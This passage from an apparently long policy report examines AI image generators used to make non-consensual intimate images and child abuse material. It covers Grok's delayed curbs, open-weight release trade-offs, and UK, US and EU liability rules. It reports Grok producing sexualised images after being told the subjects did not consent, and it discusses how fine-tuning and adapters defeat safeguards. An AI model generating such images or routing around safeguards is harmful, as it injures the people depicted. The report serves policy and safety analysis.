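- In mid- and late January, nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). It still made some sexualised images after they had warned it that the people pictured didn't consent. The public account no longer produced "the same flood", according to the version of the story in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

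X introduced its first limit eight days after Musk's post and the block on edits after two weeks. If it had introduced the first limit after two days, it might have prevented more than a million sexualised images. By the time X announced the block, Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general had opened investigations.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. In October, Ofcom disclosed further restrictions on Grok and moved towards a decision on whether X had met its duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

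X had the technical means to act much earlier. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that the lack of safeguards was a choice, made for speed, edginess and market value. Musk's post and the slow, partial limits fit that view, although they don't show what each decision-maker intended.

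Keeping the weights therefore allowed xAI to stop the abuse but didn't ensure that it would. Once X acted, the new limits applied to everyone who used Grok's account, whereas Alibaba can't impose similar limits on people who run Wan on their own computers. But a hosted service can also become less safe quickly. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found that Grok's video generator was less prominent in explicit Reddit discussions than in ordinary ones, with a ratio of 0.58. A few weeks later, Grok's image editor was producing hundreds of thousands of sexualised pictures of women.

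The paywall also provides some evidence against the futility argument. It didn't make Grok less capable, and users could still turn to Grok's own website or other tools, yet the number of images on X fell sharply. Many people apparently wouldn't pay for what they had been doing for free. Some probably continued in private, so abuse fell less than public posts did. Still, a private image usually does less damage than one posted under the woman's own photograph, where her followers can see it.

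Grok's rules also affect how much harm an open release adds. In the first week of January, someone who wanted to edit a stranger's photo to show them in a bikini could do it for free with Grok on X, and had little use for an open model. After X tightened its rules, that person had more reason to look for one.

### The benefits of open release

In 2024 the American telecommunications agency NTIA listed three benefits of open weights: more people can take part in AI research, the few large developers have less control of the market, and users don't have to share their data with another company.

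The evidence that open release has benefits is strongest for research. Much of what outsiders know about memorised photographs, concept removal and the screening of abusive adapters comes from experiments on Stable Diffusion. To test whether safeguards survived fine-tuning, researchers had to change the model's weights, which most hosted services wouldn't have allowed. Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek R1, a language model close to the state of the art, similarly let independent researchers study its safety.

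Open weights also let researchers repeat old experiments. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody outside the company can check earlier results. But some research needs more than the weights. Testing whether a model exaggerates a bias in its training pictures, for example, also requires the pictures.

Open release helps competition by sparing smaller companies the cost of training a base model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 language models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. Training an image adapter costs a few dollars. However, Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models make the chip industry less concentrated. Businesses also lose much of the benefit when a model's licence is non-commercial. The supply of open models is itself concentrated. Black Forest Labs says it is the only European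 or American laboratory releasing leading open-weight image models.

Privacy and local use matter most to users who can't send their images to an outside server, such as a hospital with patients' scans or a farmer with a poor internet connection. Open weights also give users more say over what a model may do. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the developer of a closed model imposes one view of acceptable behaviour on everyone.

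Nobody has measured these benefits in a way that can be compared directly with the harm. Black Forest Labs' 400 million downloads show demand for its founders' models, but don't measure how much good the models did. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps don't include weighing benefits against risks or assessing the downsides of withholding a model.

### Who gains and who is harmed

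The benefits of a new release, like its harms, should be measured against what existing open models already make possible. If 80 of 100 illustrators could do their work just as well with an existing open model, the new release helps only 20. This is a problem for developers who rely on the futility argument, that withholding a model is pointless because similar ones are already available. If existing models are just as good, the new one offers legitimate users little, but if the new one is much better, it probably offers abusers something new as well.

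Safeguards can partly separate a model's benefits from its potential for misuse. A furniture shop, for example, gains from sharper pictures and loses nothing if the model can't draw nudity. A few legitimate users lose out, including medical illustrators, artists who draw nudes and adults who want explicit pictures of themselves. A developer can reduce these losses by offering vetted users a less restricted version.

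Most people who gain from an open release chose to use the model or work for a company that did, but the people it harms are mainly women and children who had no say. Benefits to others don't compensate them, so a developer that wants the benefits of openness should accept some drawbacks to protect them, such as a longer hosted stage or slightly worse pictures.

Withholding every model wouldn't necessarily protect people better. If Black Forest Labs stopped publishing weights, some of its users would move to competitors' models, which failed more often in Cinder's tests. Kamachee and colleagues don't call for a ban on powerful open models, and think developers can greatly reduce NCII while still publishing the weights.

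The case for publishing is strongest when a model improves only slightly on what is already public and its safeguards have survived realistic fine-tuning. It is weakest for the first open model that can turn one photograph of a stranger into a convincing video. Its developer has good reason to withhold the weights until it has tested them, because no equivalent is publicly available yet.

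## Who is legally responsible for misuse

A developer that publishes a model without adequate testing may add to the harm, but that alone doesn't make it legally responsible. Criminal law has mostly punished people who make, possess or share illegal images. Since 2025, several legislatures have also passed laws against supplying the tools used to make them.

Mai and colleagues (November 2026) compare the law of England and Wales with American law. For child sexual abuse material, English law covers making, possessing and sharing images, supplying tools to make them, and possessing instructions for making them. American federal law covers the images but not the tools. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to share intimate images without consent and gives platforms 48 hours to act on a valid removal request, but it doesn't prohibit making the images or supplying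 a model that can make them. Some states have their own rules for tools.

### Intention, design, function and safeguards

An ordinary photo editor and a "nudifier", a service that alters photographs to make people appear naked, may run on the same weights. A law against nudifiers therefore needs a test to distinguish them from ordinary editors, and legislatures have chosen different tests.

| Test | Law | What it prohibits |
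|---|---|---|
| Intention | Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing abuse material |
| Apparent purpose | UK Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 99 | Making or supplying something that a reasonable person would consider to be for making fake intimate images |
| Making or adapting for abuse | The same Act, section 72 | Making, possessing or supplying something made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images |
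| Design | Tennessee HB 0769 | Knowingly producing, distributing or possessing a tool designed to create child sexual abuse material |
| Function | Minnesota HF 1606 | Letting users undress an identifiable person in a picture |
| Missing safeguards | EU Regulation 2026/1744 | Marketing a system that foreseeably produces intimate images without consent, or child abuse material, and lacks adequate safeguards |

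A website might have one button that removes the background from a photograph and another that removes the clothes. In Texas, the owner could argue from the first button that abuse wasn't the site's sole purpose. Tennessee's law wouldn't apply unless the owner had designed the site for pictures of children. Minnesota's law would apply whatever the owner intended, because the site undresses people in photographs. The Minnesota law exempts services that require "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill by a human creator", which should protect conventional photo-editing software.

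### The two British offences

The British offence for intimate images is broader than the intent-based approach Mai and colleagues describe. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would consider a thing to be for making fake intimate images. They don't have to prove what the maker was thinking. A "thing" can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which is wide enough to include weights.

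Consent matters only as part of a defence. The maker has to prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person pictured. A company that runs an app for adults who want explicit pictures of themselves could check identities and keep records. A hobbyist who publishes the weights of a similar tool can do very little once others have downloaded them, so the defence is easier for hosted services to use.

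The offence took effect on 29 June 2026 and carries up to three years in prison. Directors also commit it if their company commits it with their consent or connivance. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, gives the police guidance on enforcing the offence.

The offence for generators of child sexual abuse images carries up to five years in prison and also covers possession. Someone who possesses or supplies such a generator has a defence if they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. The government's main target is fine-tuned models. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister explained that the images were already illegal but the fine-tuned models that help people make them were not. According to the official text of the Act, this offence is not yet in force.

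### The EU ban and its first day

The EU ban can apply to a general-purpose tool whose maker never intended abuse. The ban wasn't in the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025. The member states' governments and the European Parliament each added a version during negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban on behalf of the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, but asked legislators to ensure it didn't prohibit legitimate uses.

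The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amends the EU's AI Act and has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A provider, meaning whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, breaks the ban in either of two cases:

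- The provider intends the system to produce such material.
- The system's design makes such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who makes an intimate image of an acquaintance at home is subject to national criminal law instead. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

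*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. The journalists tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

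The journalists had good reason to use a picture of an invented woman, but it limits their test, because she isn't an identifiable person and undressing her doesn't breach the ban. A site could accept her picture and reject one of a real woman, though nothing in the reporting suggests that any site can tell them apart. The sites mostly asked users to tick a box or accept a warning confirming that they had consent. That is unlikely to be enough. Under the regulation's preamble, a system intended for intimate images should collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, who may not be the user ticking the box.

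One day is also too soon to judge enforcement, so the audit is more useful as a baseline for measuring whether regulators close these sites over the coming months. Mantzarlis and Shultz conclude that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process photographs or a legal way to test the sites with real pictures that volunteers have donated.

At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The label doesn't show which version they used or whether anyone had altered it. The ban most obviously applies to the sites' operators, and it is less clear whether it also covers Alibaba.

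### A general base model

A company that publishes a general image model is unlikely to be liable under the British, Texan or Tennessee tests, because it didn't make the model for abuse. Minnesota's law could apply to an open-weight developer, because it covers anyone who "owns or controls" the software, and a developer may own software without controlling the downloaded copies. Typing a sentence into a program also hardly counts as skilled work. But a court would have to decide whether the developer "allows" what people do on their own machines.

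The EU ban is a more serious risk. It applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system once someone adds, for example, a user interface. A developer that publishes only weights could argue that it hasn't supplied a system, but that argument is weaker if it also publishes inference code and a demo. Legislators also seem to have had open releases in mind, since under the preamble the corrections expected of a provider after reported misuse depend on how it distributed the system, "such as open-source releases".

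The EU AI Act applies to providers that put systems on the EU market, even if they are based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

If the release does count as a system, much depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Switching off a separate filter probably doesn't, so a developer couldn't rely on something like Stable Diffusion's safety checker. Training an adapter probably does, because it changes how the model works. Loading an adapter that someone else made is harder to classify, since it may take only a few clicks. If loading one isn't a significant modification, many open generators could fail the test, because few developers have checked whether their safeguards survive an adapter. If it is, a developer only has to make the unmodified model safe, which is roughly what Cinder tested for Black Forest Labs.

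According to the preamble, the safeguards must also match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The preamble lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible measures, and both can work in models with open weights. But a developer needs evidence that they work, and the companies behind the ten video models that Kamachee and colleagues examined had published almost none.

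The Commission has drafted guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the Commission adopts them, developers have no final guidance on these points. Its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices don't cover the new bans, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out.

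### An adapter of a named person

If a hobbyist uploads an adapter that reproduces an actor's face, their liability under the British test for intimate images depends on the circumstances. If the description hints at nudity and the example pictures show the actor undressed, a reasonable person would probably conclude that the adapter is for making fake intimate images. The hobbyist would have committed one offence by making it and another by supplying it. An identical file with a description about film posters would probably be lawful.

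People who download the explicit version don't commit this offence, because it doesn't cover possession. They would commit a different offence, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, if they used the adapter to make an intimate image of the actor without the actor's consent.

The EU ban fits this case less well. An adapter can't make a picture without a base model, so it may not count as a system, and a hobbyist who gives it away may not be putting anything on the market in the legal sense. Minnesota's law also fits poorly, because the adapter produces a new picture instead of altering an existing one to make someone appear nude.

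The actor may want the adapter taken down, but a hosting platform has no good way to confirm that the adapter makes intimate images of her. Generating samples to check would create the pictures she objects to. Mai and colleagues suggest comparing a reference photograph of her directly with the weights. Researchers have partly reconstructed a person's training pictures from an adapter's weights alone, but nobody has turned this into a reliable check.

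### A hosted demo without a filter

A student might build a Hugging Face Space that edits uploaded photographs and has no content filter. The British offence probably wouldn't apply at first, because a reasonable person would see it as an ordinary photo editor. It could apply if the student learned that most visitors were using the Space to undress people, as in AI Forensics' experiment, and began to promote it for that purpose.

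The student faces more legal risk under EU law. In AI Forensics' tests, seven of nine models complied with a plain request to undress someone, so the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, and the Space has no safeguards. The preamble sets higher expectations for providers that keep effective control through a web interface, such as tracking and reporting misuse. A student who gives the tool away for fun might again argue that they haven't put it on the market, but a company that built the same Space to attract customers couldn't make that argument.

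Hugging Face's legal responsibility depends partly on whether it only stores a model or also runs it. A site that only stores someone else's model isn't obviously the model's provider under the EU ban. It still has duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up. A site that also runs the model for visitors is more involved, but the regulation containing the ban doesn't settle whether that makes the site a provider.

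Under the British Act, a host that unknowingly stores a generator doesn't commit the offence if it removes the file promptly after learning what it is. This protection covers storage and transmission but doesn't expressly cover running a user's program on the host's own processors, so a court might not extend it to Spaces.

Minnesota's law is the strictest on hosts. Hugging Face controls the website, the visitor needs no skill, and the law does not require proof of what the student intended.

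### Two harmless components

Mai and colleagues describe a case in which one developer publishes a general model for filling in parts of a picture, someone else publishes an adapter for a person's face, and a third person combines them to make intimate images. Neither publisher has done anything wrong in this case. Because neither component would make such images alone, legal tests of a single tool's design or purpose may miss both.

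Some research has found that a model's ability to combine concepts is roughly the product of its abilities to produce each one. Suppose the model draws a convincing naked body in 90% of attempts and an adapter produces a recognisable face in 90%. If the two are independent, about 81% of pictures will have both. If the developer had suppressed nudity so that it appeared in only 5% of attempts, the figure would fall to 4.5%. Although the developer of the base model bears little of the blame, it can therefore prevent much of the harm.

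Some researchers propose holding the maker of a fine-tuned model liable only for harmful abilities that the base model lacked. Here the adapter adds a face but no sexual content, so its maker would not be liable. That seems fair to someone who shared an adapter for parody. Responsibility falls on the person who combined the parts. That person may have "adapted a thing" under British law, and commits a separate offence by creating the image.

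Proving intent can still be difficult. If the police seize a computer with several models but no prompts or pictures, they may be able to show what the models can do together but not what their owner wanted them for. Filenames, advertisements and the forum where a file circulated would help. For cases without such evidence, Mai and colleagues suggest two measurements: how readily a model produces abusive material compared with other content, and how much easier it makes producing that material than existing tools did. There is no agreed method yet for making either measurement on image models, and they found no prosecutions in either country that could show how much evidence a court would require.

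### Open-source exemptions and labelling

The AI Act has two exemptions for open-source releases, and neither exempts a developer from the Act's prohibitions. The first frees many open-source systems from the Act's other requirements, except its transparency rules. The second frees providers of open-source general-purpose models from writing some technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

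The second exemption matters only for large models. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* explains that the Commission's 2025 guidelines cover models that generate images or video from text. The guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10²³ operations of training computation. The model card for Stable Diffusion 2 lists 200,000 hours of training on A100 processors. If the processors ran at 40% of their maximum speed, that is about 9 × 10²² operations, so the model would probably fall just below the threshold. Many newer models may well exceed it.

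The licence must also let anyone use, change and share the model. The first Qwen-Image and the smaller FLUX.2 [klein] meet that condition, but Qwen-Image-2.1 and FLUX 3 Image Klein don't, because both restrict commercial use. Developers that tighten their licences for business reasons therefore lose the exemption too.

The transparency rules require providers of image generators to mark pictures as AI-generated in a form that software can read. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The marking requirement is hard to meet in practice for open weights, because users can leave out a separate marking program.

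California's AI Transparency Act deals with the same problem through licences. It applies to developers of generators with more than a million monthly users and requires a hidden disclosure in each picture. A developer that licenses its generator must require licensees to keep this feature. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A 2025 amendment delayed the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

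That duty is hard to reconcile with Apache 2.0, which a developer can't revoke. Black Forest Labs could end a business customer's licence for its larger models, but it couldn't do the same to someone who removed the marking from the smaller FLUX.2 [klein]. It is also unclear how a developer would count the monthly users of a model that people run at home.

The amendment gives hosting platforms their own duty from 1 January 2027. A site that offers weights or source code for download may not knowingly make available a generator that doesn't add the hidden disclosures. The word "knowingly" matters because Hugging Face can't test millions of models. But once someone reports that a popular generator lacks the feature, the site will have trouble claiming it didn't know.

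### Are the weights illegal images?

If weights legally counted as images, prosecutors could use the existing offences and wouldn't need new laws on tools. Official guidance in Britain and the United States treats data that someone can convert into an illegal image as equivalent to the image. This stops people escaping a possession charge by keeping their pictures in a zip file. It may also cover weights, depending on whether someone can recover a particular picture from them. Copyright cases over memorised works depend on a similar question.

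The risk that a base model has memorised an illegal image is small but hard to rule out. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found about one near copy for every 3,200 pictures they targeted in Stable Diffusion 1.4. LAION contained more than 3,200 suspected abuse images. At the same rate, the model would have memorised about one of them, though the true number is probably lower because the researchers targeted the most duplicated pictures. Ordinary researchers can't lawfully run the same search on abuse images. If one were recoverable, a strict reading of the guidance could treat millions of people who downloaded the model for innocent reasons as holding an illegal image.

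An adapter trained on a few dozen abuse images is a stronger candidate, since small adapters memorise more easily. But a court would want high confidence that a particular picture was in the training set, and Mai and colleagues report that the error rates of current tests for this aren't consistently low enough. The tests work better on small, heavily trained adapters than on base models.

Once the new British offence is in force, it will matter less whether the file contains an abuse image. Prosecutors will instead have to show that someone made or adapted the file to create such images.

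### Why testing for abuse material is risky

When a model fails a safety test for child sexual abuse material, the tester has created an illegal image. If a company tries 1,000 prompts and the model fails on 1% of them, the company's staff have created ten such images and may also possess them. Good intentions don't necessarily protect the staff. This is why Stability AI tested for adult nudity instead, and why Africa and colleagues trained their detector on age.

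American law adds uncertainty about which images are illegal. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that entirely synthetic sexual images of children are protected speech unless they are obscene or show an identifiable real child. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and artistic value, so a tester can't know in advance whether a model's next image will be illegal. Mai and colleagues found no exemption for testing in American law.

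In November 2025, the British government announced a plan to let "authorised testers", including technology companies and child-safety charities, check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act now lets the government authorise organisations to do this, and the defence it provides also covers intimate images of adults. The defence was not yet usable when Mai and colleagues wrote. The EU regulation allows testing for compliance with its ban on child abuse material only where national law provides a defence, so a test lawful in one member state could be a crime in another.

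Once the British legal defence takes effect, an authorised charity could fine-tune an open model without asking the developer and check whether the model's safeguards survive. To test a hosted model, the charity would need the company's permission to submit requests that would normally get the charity's account closed.
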